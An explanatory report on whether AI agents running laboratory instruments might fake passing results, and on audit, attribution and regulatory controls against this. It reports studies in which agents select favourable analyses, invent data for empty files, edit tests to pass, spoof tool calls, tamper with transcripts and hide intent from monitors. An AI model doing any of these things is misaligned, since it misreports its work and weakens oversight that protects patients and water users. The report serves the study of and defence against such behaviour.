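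Coding agents, which write and run their own programs, have even more analyses to choose from. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". An agent with a fixed analysis plan should find a statistically significant effect by chance in about 5 percent of such trials. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54 percent of trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74 percent, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 percent and GPT-6-Luna in 98 percent.

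The data covered nine outcomes at two dates. If these 18 measurements were independent, at least one would be significant by chance in about 60 percent of trials, just as a bad batch eventually passes if a laboratory retests it enough times. Opus could have reached its rate by picking the best of the 18. The two GPT models probably searched further, through subgroups or alternative statistical models. The prompt included an invitation to explore and a request to discuss how exploratory the finding was. An agent that picks the best of many results and discloses this has done roughly what the user asked, but it still greatly overstates the result's statistical significance.

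Gunsilius and colleagues tested whether an AI agent's results influenced its choice of analysis. They gave GPT-6-Luna real data from a well-known study of the minimum wage and fast-food jobs and asked for the most statistically compelling finding, then repeated the task on 3,000 random subsets of the restaurants. The agent chose its original analysis in 12.6 percent of the subsets where that analysis gave an equally strong or stronger result, but in only 7.2 percent of the others. Its reported p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no effect, bunched just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. The auditors' readings in Gujarat similarly bunched below the pollution limit.

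Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such pattern on the same data. After apparently running about 30 analyses, it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Sonnet often recognised the original study, which might have explained this result, but disguising the data made almost no difference. The same model had reported false effects in 74 percent of the simulated trials, so its good behaviour here does not carry over to every task.

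Findings about particular models also go out of date quickly. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents pro- or anti-immigration views, and the agents tended to report results that matched. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of 18 agents with anti-immigration views, 13 found that immigration significantly reduced support for welfare, while 9 of 19 with pro-immigration views found that it significantly increased support. But with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned view.

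AI agents can still follow direct instructions to favour a particular result. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to choose, from the defensible analyses, the result that best fitted the hypothesis. One agent supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs with this instruction, compared with 2 of 20 without it. It also relaxed its standard of proof, quoting a rule set in advance in only 2 of its 20 conclusions, down from 10. The other agent more often adopted a rule under which either of two results would count as support. A drug laboratory that writes its retesting rule after seeing the results can similarly choose a rule that favours the result it wants.

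### Agents running real instruments

Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) connected language models to an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it, in *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*. They gave the models 100 tasks, from looking up instructions to capturing and analysing images. GPT-4o did best, but made coding errors in 21.7 percent of attempts and failed to follow instructions in 15 percent. The other three models had total error rates between 52 and 67 percent.

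Mandal and colleagues warn that an agent that departs from its instructions can damage an expensive instrument. But the agent's departures brought it no apparent benefit, so they look like errors rather than gaming. The models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) describes a task much closer to the work of a testing laboratory. An agent used a liquid chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer to compare 28 small reaction mixtures, most of them attempts to make a dye with different oxidants. The agent chose the order of the injections, interpreted the peaks and decided which samples to repeat. At one point it worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher.

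The agent flagged two samples as failed transfers and a third as poor quality, and it injected all of them more than once or excluded them from part of the analysis. Human analysts have misused repeat injections and exclusions to get rid of unwelcome results. But in this case, organic chemists confirmed the failures and the agent's reading of the spectra, and its ranking of the oxidants matched one from scripted peak integration. The agent calculated that the best samples from three middling oxidants gave 6.8 to 8.2 percent of the top sample's response. The researchers got 7.4 to 8.2 percent when they integrated the same chromatograms separately in Agilent's software.

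The study is good evidence of the agent's competence but little evidence about its honesty, because its results had no limit to meet and it had nothing to gain from any particular ranking. The agent also could not command the instrument directly. Software checked each request and rejected 12 in the first hour, including an injection that the agent submitted before the researcher had enabled it to run experiments. The only bypass of the approval procedure began when the researcher raised the limit on injections from 20 to 30. The change went straight into the campaign's record because the software had no way to amend an approved plan.

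*Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026) describes an agent that handled failed calculations. A laboratory had measured how 203 thin films of gallium oxide transmitted light, and its usual fitting procedure gave a value for 183 of them. The agent kept those values and adjusted the fit within set bounds for the other 20. It recovered values for 16 and returned none for the remaining 4. Reprocessing only the failures would look suspicious in a drug laboratory, but these films counted as failures because the procedure had produced no reliable number for them, not because the number was unwelcome. The four missing values also suggest that the agent did not keep adjusting the fit until every film had a value.

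### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known argument over an automated laboratory's results concerns A-Lab and predates most of this work. A team from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described A-Lab, which made inorganic compounds, in November 2023. It combined computer predictions, knowledge from published papers, robots and automated analysis, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). The team reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted.

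A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystalline powder scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software fitted a calculated pattern for the target compound to the measured one and estimated how much of the powder was the target. If the target made up most of the powder, the synthesis counted as a success.

In a 2024 critique, outside chemists including Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton rejected many of those successes. They argued that the automated fitting was unreliable and that about two thirds of the claimed compounds were probably already known. The main problem was disorder, in which different metal atoms are mixed at random over the same positions. The predictions assumed that the atoms would sit in separate, regular positions. A disordered material is a different material, often a known one,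 but its diffraction pattern is very similar. The ordered compound should show some extra, usually weak peaks, so software that accepts a fit without them can misidentify a known material as new. The critics concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Its team defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

A January 2026 correction to the A-Lab paper revised its claims about novelty and about which syntheses had worked. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey that reports the correction, therefore treats A-Lab as evidence that such a system can be integrated, not as a count of new materials. *LAP* (2026), which proposes a standard way for agents to control instruments, reports successful syntheses for 36 of 57 targets.

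The dispute is best understood as one about error, since nobody has shown that the software changed its fits to score more successes. But its mistakes favoured the laboratory, because a lenient fit turns failures into successes much more often than the reverse. A-Lab also assessed its own results, and the challenge to those assessments came from chemists outside the project.

### No known case in a regulated laboratory

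Critics have said the simulated experiments lack realism. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of behaviour that might let AI systems escape human control, including specification gaming. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole behaviour and would apply outside the experiment. No study scored highly on the last of these. For specification gaming, the reviewers found two studies with positive results and called the evidence "weakly plausible", a judgement of its quality rather than an estimate of probability.

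The review covers models released up to mid-2025. Many of the models described above are newer, but the criticism still applies to much of the work on them. An empty file or an impossible test forces a choice that an agent would seldom face in ordinary work, so the results may overstate how often agents cheat. They could also understate it, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models occasionally remarked that they might be under test.

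None of these studies or incidents is a public case of an AI agent altering a regulated drug or environmental test. This is weak reassurance, because language-model agents have only recently begun to run instruments, and inspectors visited Able Laboratories seven times without finding its fraud. The experiments also did not test the most relevant situation, since the agent on the chromatograph had no limit to meet and the agents that cheated to meet a target did so on computers. A more informative experiment would give an agent a real chromatograph, a batch slightly outside its limit and a manager who hopes it will pass, then compare the baselines it draws with those it draws for a batch comfortably within the limit.

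## What carries over from human analysts to AI agents, and what does not

With no known case in a regulated laboratory, predictions about how AI agents will behave there depend partly on an analogy with human analysts. The argument runs as follows:

1. Laboratory fraud has occurred where one party controlled both the work and the evidence by which others judged it.
2. An AI lab agent with access to an instrument and its data system holds the same position.
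3. Its developer has trained it, or its user has told it, to produce passing results.
4. Laboratories should therefore expect the same kinds of act from it.

AI researchers have made similar comparisons for at least a decade. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) traced some specification gaming to Goodhart's law, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likened it to companies finding immoral but legal ways to make a profit. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compared theories of human crime with recent incidents involving AI agents. Routine activity theory was among the best fits. It takes the offender's motive for granted and explains a crime by an available target that nobody is effectively protecting. Theories that depend on emotion or social ties mostly did not fit. These comparisons concern companies and offenders in general, so applying them to testing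 laboratories is a further inference.

### Control over the work and the evidence

Able Laboratories fits the first premise closely, since Shashikant Shah ran both the laboratory and the department that checked it. Such control over the evidence gives people an opportunity to cheat, but it is a poor predictor of whether they will. Most testing laboratories produce both the results and the quality checks behind them, and nobody knows how many are dishonest. In Gujarat, auditors took the readings under both the old system and the new one, yet they gave far fewer false passes under the new one.

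*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two ways of gaming a check. In the "Goodhart regime", an agent puts its effort into whatever the check measures, much as an analyst retests a batch until it passes. In the "Campbell regime", it weakens the check itself, as an analyst does by switching off an audit trail. The paper conjectures that a capable enough agent could degrade its checks faster than people improve them.

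Whether an agent is in the same position as a human analyst depends on its permissions. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that mixed dyes to match a target colour, working unattended for more than 24 hours over six campaigns. The system chose every mixture, dispensed every volume and took every measurement, but letting the agent plan the robot's physical steps was still a future goal. In the chromatography experiment by Liu and colleagues, separate software had to authorise the agent's actions. An agent can test into compliance without handling samples if it can reprocess chromatograms and choose which result to report.

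### Training and instructions that reward a pass

The premise that agents learn to produce passing results has the least direct support. The evidence comes mainly from programming, where developers often reward models for answers that pass automatic tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that Anthropic partly blamed such training for Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing special cases to pass tests. Nobody has shown that this habit carries over to chromatography.

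A laboratory's own instructions could have a more direct effect. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models research tasks that they could not honestly complete. In three of the tasks, the data file was empty or held far too little data. When the instructions forbade the agents to stop or report failure, they invented data in 57 percent of runs and did not disclose it in 21 percent of all runs. Without those instructions, the figures were 56 percent and 3 percent, so the instructions mainly affected whether the agents disclosed that they had invented data. The models included GPT-5.2 and others of its generation, so current ones may behave differently.

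An agent told only to measure benzene has no comparable reason to prefer a low number. The premises therefore support a weaker conclusion than the one above. An agent with an analyst's permissions and a target to meet may falsify data, as some analysts have, and how often it does so will depend heavily on the model and its instructions.

### Human acts and their equivalents

In the table, "simulation" means a task done entirely on a computer, and "inferred" means the agent's behaviour is predicted from the human cases. No act is rated "observed in a laboratory", because the studies with real instruments found competent work and errors but no gaming.

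| What a person does | What an agent would do | Evidence that agents do it |
|---|---|---|
| Redraws a baseline so that a failing sample passes | Changes the integration settings for that sample only | Inferred |
| Repeats a test and reports only the pass | Tries several analyses and reports the most favourable | Observed in simulation (Gunsilius and colleagues) |
| Leaves failing results out of the record | Leaves poor runs out of the total | Observed in simulation (Li and colleagues) |
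| Drops a calibration standard that doesn't fit | Sets awkward data aside and fits a curve to the rest | Observed in simulation (Yang and colleagues) |
| Alters a failed calibration check | Edits the tests of its own work, or writes a special case to pass them | Observed in simulation (Ozer and Nti) |
| Reports results for samples nobody tested | Invents data for an empty file | Observed in simulation (Yang and colleagues) |
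| Fills gaps in a notebook with invented details | Makes up missing steps and gives them a false source | Observed in simulation (Yang and colleagues) |
| Falsifies or deletes the electronic record | Falsifies the log of its own commands | Observed in a security evaluation, outside any laboratory (Ozer and Nti) |
| Swaps vials or skips a preparation step | Sends the robot to another vial or shortens the procedure | Inferred |

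Two of the simulated cases come close to laboratory work. Kimi 2.5 Pro, analysing how the speed of a flame changed with pressure, found a jump in the data. It separated the points beyond the jump, fitted the rest almost perfectly and presented the jump as a physical discovery, without considering that it might be a measurement error. In another task, it turned an incomplete notebook into a procedure for making copper nanoparticles. It inserted a centrifuge speed and a solvent where the notebook had clearly marked gaps, and attributed them to the scientific literature.

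Other studies also provide evidence that AI agents invent results. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80 percent of the cases inspected. There is no such evidence for the acts most specific to chromatography, moving a baseline and swapping a vial.

### Agents have no wages or jobs to protect

Agents lack some of the human motives for fraud. An analyst may fake a calibration check to avoid several hours of repairs, but an agent doesn't get tired or want to go home. It may therefore have less reason to take shortcuts when it could get an honest result by taking longer, though limits on its time or compute could recreate the pressure.

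Fabrication doesn't require a personal motive. USGS found no personal gain behind the altered results at its Lakewood laboratory. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a May 2026 task in which an OpenAI model, still in training, had to find county earnings data. It failed to get the data, then reported nine values as copied from a chart on the website. They think the case partly fits strain theory, which holds that people who can't reach a goal by legitimate means turn to illegitimate ones. An agent can be unable to reach a goal legitimately without feeling frustrated.

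In an exploratory analysis, Ozer and Nti found that telling agents they had repeatedly failed and been criticised raised cheating from 68 to 86 percent among the three models that cheated in the main experiment. Threatening the agents with shutdown made no difference. If they had been cheating to protect themselves from shutdown, the threat should have had more effect.

The person giving the instructions may also have a motive for fraud. A laboratory owner who wants to keep a customer has the same interest in a passing result whether a person or an agent does the analysis. If the agent complies with a request to falsify data, the owner may no longer need a chemist's cooperation. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) uses a benchmark of 1,350 research-related prompts to examine why language models sometimes comply with such requests.

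### Training for honesty and testing before use

Laboratories already train people to be honest. Slides from the Wadsworth Center (2014), New York State's public health laboratory, list required topics including examples of ethical breaches, how to report them and their consequences. Developers can train a model far more intensively than a laboratory can train an analyst, but the results differ greatly between models. In the experiment by Ozer and Nti, two Claude models reported the contradictory test in 238 of 240 episodes.

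But good behaviour in one kind of task may not extend to another. The models that Yang and colleagues tested never peeked at test data or reported only their best measures in the tasks designed to tempt them, but they invented data when a file was empty. Training can also teach concealment. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment in which penalising a model for "bad thoughts" in its visible reasoning led it to hide its intent and keep misbehaving.

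Agents nevertheless have the advantage that a laboratory can give them hundreds of opportunities to cheat before using them, which no employer could do with a job applicant. The 600 episodes in Ozer and Nti's main experiment cost $14.23. Claude did not cheat in any of its 240 episodes, but if the episodes were independent, a true cheating rate of 1.2 percent would still have had a 5 percent chance of producing that result. At that rate, a laboratory with 1,000 similarly tempting tests a year would have about 12 altered results. The rate could be higher if the laboratory's work differs from the test episodes, or if the model can distinguish between them.

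### Logging everything an agent does

A laboratory can record every command an agent gives and often its written reasoning, which is much more than it knows about a human analyst. But Able's complete audit trail did not stop the fraud there because nobody read it, and agents could produce far more to read. OpenAI has said that reviewing petabytes of its agents' logs will take months, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid.

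The log also has to be kept where the agent can't alter it. In the Hugging Face incident, about 7 percent of the transcripts that investigators examined contained spoofed tool calls, which misrepresent the commands an agent has run. At least 20 percent of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts. Ozer and Nti, who report these figures, kept their own records outside the agents' environment.

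An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not show why the agent acted. Anthropic at first described several security incidents as mainly operational failures, partly because its models had written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore treat such reasoning as the agent's account of what it did, much as an investigator would treat an analyst's explanation.

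### A biased result does the same harm without intent

EPA defines laboratory fraud as deliberate, and *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (2025) points out that fraud statutes require proof of an intent to deceive. If an AI system can't have such an intent, it can't commit fraud in the legal sense.

A household drinks the same contaminated water whether an analyst knowingly falsified a calibration check or an AI agent adjusted it because similar adjustments had been rewarded in training. A bias towards passing is also more dangerous than ordinary carelessness. Random errors fail some clean wells and pass some contaminated ones, and the false failures prompt someone to investigate. An agent that errs only towards passing produces no false failures to prompt an investigation.

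An agent's work can still count as an "inappropriate procedure", a category the EPA Office of Inspector General uses without needing to prove intent.

### Why intent still matters for the remedy

A laboratory that finds a biased result needs to know why it happened. If the instructions were contradictory, rewriting them may be enough; a single sentence was enough in Ozer and Nti's experiment. If the agent misjudges peaks of a certain shape, the laboratory can correct the method. But if the agent moves baselines because that produces a pass, blocking manual integration may only lead it to repeat the test. In that case, the laboratory would have to recheck other results near their limits, including those the agent reached by other means.

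*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a definition of intent that doesn't depend on what an agent feels or thinks. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if it chose one course of action over another because of that outcome. The test is whether it would have chosen differently if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

This test could work on a chromatogram, though that is an inference. Suppose an agent lowers a baseline, which raises a batch's result from 97.2 to 98.1 percent, just above the minimum of 98.0. The laboratory then gives the agent the same file with a minimum of 95.0, so the batch passes with either baseline. The laboratory would need to run both versions many times, because an agent's choices vary from run to run. If the agent usually leaves the baseline alone when the minimum is 95.0, it probably moved it before to pass the batch. If it moves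 the baseline just as often, it is more likely to be misreading the peak.

Legal scholars disagree about how the law should treat intent in AI agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that current law can't hold an AI agent responsible for a crime, because the agent lacks legal personhood and intent. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes inferring a stand-in for intent from the goals a system pursues, as courts infer a company's intent from its policies. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) warns that refusing to recognise any intent in an algorithm would make some laws unenforceable.

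Lemieux and Abouzeid separate the duty to prevent harm from blame. They assign that duty to whoever controls the relevant conditions, not to the AI system. In a testing laboratory, the duty would presumably fall to the developer for the agent's training and to the laboratory for its permissions and instructions. Criminal cases could still be hard to prove. Prosecutors failed to convict any of the eight Intertek employees who stood trial. A manager who only told an agent to "get the calibration to pass" would leave less evidence of a plan than one who gave the order to a chemist.

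### Punishment, shame and colleagues

Fear of punishment may have little effect on an agent. In the simulated society described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. It had been instructed to create conflict, so this is an extreme case. Punishing an account would also achieve little, because the user can start another copy under a new name, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out. The owner, however, can still lose money, a licence or their freedom.

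The prospect of detection deters some models more than others. In exploratory comparisons by Ozer and Nti, a notice that a human auditor would review every change cut GPT-5.6's cheating rate from 97 to 75 percent and Kimi K3's from 95 to 43 percent. The notice made little difference to the rates for DeepSeek and Qwen, but when those two models cheated, they considered the risk of detection much more often if they had seen it. One Qwen agent reasoned that an auditor would understand why it had edited the test.

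Replacing analysts with agents may also remove colleagues who would have noticed something wrong, like the employee who exposed Able Laboratories. Agents can object too, and some refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but the human investigators got most of their evidence afterwards from records. Nobody has shown that laboratories could rely on one agent to report another.

### One model in many laboratories

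If many laboratories use the same model, they may all have the same fault. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes this problem, known as algorithmic monoculture. If 50 laboratories each had a 2 percent chance of a fault that makes contaminated water pass, the expected number of faulty laboratories would be one, whether or not the faults were independent.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
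|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one laboratory is faulty | 64% | 2% |
| Chance that all 50 are faulty | Practically zero | 2% |
| Chance that a second laboratory shares the first one's fault | 2% | 100% |

The last row matters most for detection. If two laboratories test a split sample but use the same faulty agent to process their data, their results may agree and appear to confirm each other.

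Choosing another supplier's model may help only partly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of 224 programming problems in which programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as independent errors would have allowed. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), similar agents may also be poor at overseeing each other.

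The size of the problem is uncertain. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the estimated excess agreement between models can almost disappear when researchers choose a different baseline for what independent models would do. Copies of one model also don't always work alike. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues ran two coding agents 20 times each on the same immigration data. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as human research teams, and Claude Code used a wider one. Yet most of the Claude Code runs supported the hypothesis when told to, which suggests that copies can respond to pressure in the same way even when they choose different methods.

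### Running the same agent again

Investigators can't return an analyst to the moment before a decision and see what happens if the result is different. They can do something close to this with an agent, provided that the laboratory has kept the data, the instructions and the exact version of the model. Gunsilius and colleagues use such replays to correct an agent's statistics. They run the agent on many subsets of the data and calculate

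λ = (how often it chooses the analysis when the result looks favourable) ÷ (how often it chooses the analysis overall)

If λ is 1, the result doesn't affect the choice of analysis. If there is no real effect and the original test is valid, the corrected p-value is λ times the reported one, by Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03 and chooses that analysis in 12 percent of favourable subsets but only 6 percent of all subsets. Then λ, the ratio of those two rates, is 2, and the corrected p-value is 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold. In simulations, this correction reduced the agents' high rate of false findings to about 5 percent. The agents' own attempts to correct for their searching did not fix the problem.

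A drug or water laboratory could use replays to look for a similar preference for passing results, although nobody appears to have tried this with regulated data. A replay can't recover a powder that has dissolved or show that the right liquid went into a vial. The method also assumes that the person giving the instructions chose them without seeing the results. A manager who rewrites the instructions after each failure is helping to select the results, and a replay can't rerun the manager's decisions.

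## Applying laboratory controls to AI agents

The records a replay needs resemble the evidence that ALCOA+ and Part 11 already require drug laboratories to keep about their analysts. Many of these requirements apply to an AI lab agent without change. For example, its records need timestamps from a trustworthy clock, and it must not overwrite raw data. But the rules were written for human analysts, so some need more detail when an agent does the work.

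### Attributing work to an agent

An inspector can question the analyst named in an audit-trail entry, but an entry under "agent" identifies neither a person nor the model version. The version matters because two versions of one model can behave differently, as Gunsilius and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet. To make an agent's work attributable, a laboratory would have to record the exact model version, the agent's full instructions and permissions, and the person who set the task and answers for the result. The instructions may also show whether a manager asked for a passing result.

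A laboratory may not know which version of an agent it is using. Many agents run on a vendor's computers, and Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (good manufacturing practice) that the vendor can change the model, its standing instructions or its safety filters on its own schedule. A contract that fixes the version would help. The laboratory could also check the agent daily, as it checks an instrument. The agent would process the same stored chromatograms several times, and the laboratory would compare its choices with those it made during validation. This should reveal a large change in behaviour, but not one that affects only kinds of peaks that are not in the test set.

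The agent also needs its own account. European regulators and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates, are revising their rules on computerised systems. Under the draft, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, sharing an account that can change data or settings is a violation of data integrity. An agent that uses an analyst's login would break that rule, and the audit trail would attribute the agent's actions to the analyst. The draft also limits users to the access their role requires, according to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*, and separates administrators' rights from users' rights, according to ECA Academy's *Annex 11 Draft*. The laboratory has to apply these limits to the whole computer, because an agent that is not allowed to delete a run in the chromatography data system (CDS) could still delete the file if it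 has administrator rights to the disk.

### Keeping the attempts an agent discards

The original record of an agent's work must include the attempts it discarded. Suppose an agent exports the raw signal from the CDS, tries 30 baselines in its own workspace and then enters the most favourable one in the CDS. The CDS will record only one integration. This would be equivalent to a trial injection, except that it uses no sample or instrument time. To prevent it, the laboratory must either keep the raw signal out of the agent's workspace or log every command run there and every result returned.

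Such a log soon becomes too long to read. The median run in the machine-learning tasks that Li and colleagues studied contained 264 commands. An agent that completed 40 such runs a day would issue 10,560 commands, and a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need 29 hours to read them all.

Ordinary software could reduce the log to a list of events that always need a person's attention, such as changed settings, repeated injections, aborted runs and excluded results. Before releasing the batch, the reviewer would read that list and the complete logs of a few randomly chosen runs. The list would miss any event its designers hadn't thought to include, just as one laboratory's audit trail missed an aborted capsule test.

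### Human signatures and the Purolea letter

In Part 11, eCFR's *§ 11.100 General requirements* ties each electronic signature to one individual, so an agent can't sign for a result. A person has to sign, on a system the agent can't access. If the agent operates a computer where a reviewer is logged in, it may be able to press the approval button itself.

A human signature gives little assurance if the signer hasn't checked the work. The FDA addressed this problem in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April 2026 to a small drug manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan. Purolea made homeopathic products, including some labelled as relief for shingles and genital herpes. It told investigators that it had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records to comply with FDA requirements. The FDA found that Purolea had not adequately reviewed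 these documents, which violated the rule that makes a manufacturer's quality unit responsible for approving them.

Purolea had also distributed drugs without validating its manufacturing process. When investigators raised this, the company said it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. The company has stopped making drugs. If it resumes and uses AI for this kind of work, the FDA requires an authorised person from its quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

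The FDA's complaint about AI concerned over-reliance, not specification gaming. The letter did not allege that an agent had altered data or tried to pass a check, and the agents it described wrote documents instead of running instruments. Investigators also found insects and filth in Purolea's building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes.

According to the letter, using an agent does not reduce the manufacturer's responsibility. Human approval may not catch a missing requirement, because the reviewer has to know the requirement to notice that it is missing. For example, a reviewer who had never heard of process validation could have read every page the agent wrote and approved it.

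### Europe's draft exclusion of generative AI

European regulators have proposed a stricter approach. In July 2025 they opened a consultation on the Annex 11 revision and two other drafts, which European Medicines Agency (EMA) inspectors wrote with PIC/S, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. One of these drafts, PIC/S's new *Annex 22*, covers critical uses of AI in drug manufacturing, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

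The draft requires a model in a critical application to be static, meaning it does not keep learning, and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In non-critical applications, qualified staff must make sure the output suits its purpose. A test that decides whether a company can release a batch is critical, so a language-model agent could not run it.

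The exclusion makes sense for validation, because a test of a model is good evidence of its later behavior only if the model stays the same. It would not prevent all biased results, since a deterministic program can shave every impurity peak by the same amount. But a model whose output varies between runs gives a dishonest user another way to test into compliance. If an agent chooses a baseline that produces a passing result in 10 percent of its attempts at one chromatogram, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one pass.

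The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry body, opposed the exclusion and wanted regulators to allow generative models in critical uses if a company had rigorously evaluated them and justified the risk (ISPE, 2025). It also argued that dividing uses into critical and non-critical was too crude, and that the draft did not define "direct impact". ISPE's members would benefit from looser rules, but its criticism of how the draft classifies uses is fair. An agent that only decides the order of injections might seem non-critical, yet the order could determine whether a failing sample is discovered before or after the suitability test.

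Drapeau notes that the draft never uses the word "agent", although vendors are now selling agents to drug companies. He also thinks that some of the draft's controls could not work for a language model. A company can't show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen, and a model's explanation of a decision may not accurately describe how the model reached it. These criticisms arguably support the exclusion, because they show how hard it would be to prove that such a model is fit for critical work.

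He replies that drug companies already depend on people, who also vary, and control the risk by qualifying them for particular tasks. He would have companies qualify each reviewer to work with a particular system and version on a particular task. The comparison works for day-to-day variation, but a vendor's update can change every copy of an agent overnight, while a laboratory seldom replaces its whole staff at once.

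The consultation on Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026). EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to consider whether safeguards could make generative models acceptable. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions for experts, including whether safeguards could reliably prevent fabricated data and whether some critical decisions would be unsafe with any combination of safeguards and human oversight. EMA had invited academics and other regulators, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) scheduled speakers from industry associations to lead all six topics on the open day. The drafters met privately on the second day.

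Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, told O'Connell (2026) in May that Annex 22's drafters were considering whether to judge models by their impact and risk instead of by whether they are deterministic (*What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*). EMA aimed to send the final text to the European Commission by the end of 2026 (*The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group*, 2026), and at a June meeting it expected publication in early 2027 (*Final Minutes*, 2026). The annex was still a draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

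### An agent that runs a release assay

Suppose a laboratory outside Europe lets an agent run a liquid-chromatography test of a drug's purity. The limits are 98.0 to 102.0 percent, and the batch actually contains 97.2 percent. The sequence has 16 injections: one blank, five of a standard, two of a second standard prepared separately, two from each of three sample preparations, and two more of the first standard at the end. The table shows one way to divide the work.

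| Decision | What the agent may do | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Integration method | Propose a change to the whole run | The chemist who validated the test, with the quality unit's approval |
| Voiding a run | Report a fault | Fixed rules until the sample results are visible, then a quality reviewer |
| Repeat injections | Request them | A quality reviewer, up to a maximum set in advance |
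| Weights | Read them | The balance, which sends them directly to the CDS |
| Split samples | Nothing | The quality unit, after the agent's result is final |
| Raw data | Read them after the suitability test passes | The CDS stores them; the reviewer, client and regulator can read them |
| Accounts and audit trail | Nothing | An administrator with no stake in the result |

The CDS applies the same integration method to all 16 injections, so the agent can't raise a result from 97.2 to 98.1 by lowering the baseline under the samples alone. This rule addresses the practice at Intas, where an analyst changed the settings for an impurity but not for its standard. It wouldn't catch a bias in the method itself, such as a threshold that trims small peaks more than large ones. The laboratory also has to name the method before the run starts, or the agent could choose the most favourable of several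 approved methods.

The software keeps the sample signals hidden until the blank and the standards have passed the suitability test, so the agent can't deliberately fail the test in response to unfavorable sample results, a trick McDowall describes human analysts using. Separate software with fixed rules stops the pump if the pressure becomes dangerous. Once the samples are visible, only a quality reviewer can void the run, and only with evidence that doesn't depend on the result, such as a leak that someone has found. This arrangement would miss a fault that the agent caused on purpose after seeing the samples, if the fault looked genuine.

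The laboratory compares the 16 injections it planned with the number of raw files in the CDS and with the count kept by the autosampler, the device that injects the vials. If there are 16 files but the autosampler has made 18 injections, two are missing from the record. This comparison would expose unofficial injections like those at Apotex and Ava, including any made from the instrument's own control panel. It would not detect repeated processing of the same signal, so the laboratory has to count integrations and exports too. It would also miss swapped vials, because they don't change the number of injections.

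At Able, an analyst changed a sample's weight in the software until the tablets passed. Here the balance sends the weight to the CDS through a validated connection, as the draft Annex 11 recommends, and the agent can't edit it. But the connection can't detect a misfilled flask. One extra millilitre in the standard's 100 mL flask would raise the batch's result from 97.2 to 98.2 percent, and the batch would pass. If the software averages that standard's response with that of a second, correctly prepared standard, the result is 97.7 percent and the batch still fails. If one robot overfilled both flasks, the batch would pass, so a person should prepare the second standard.

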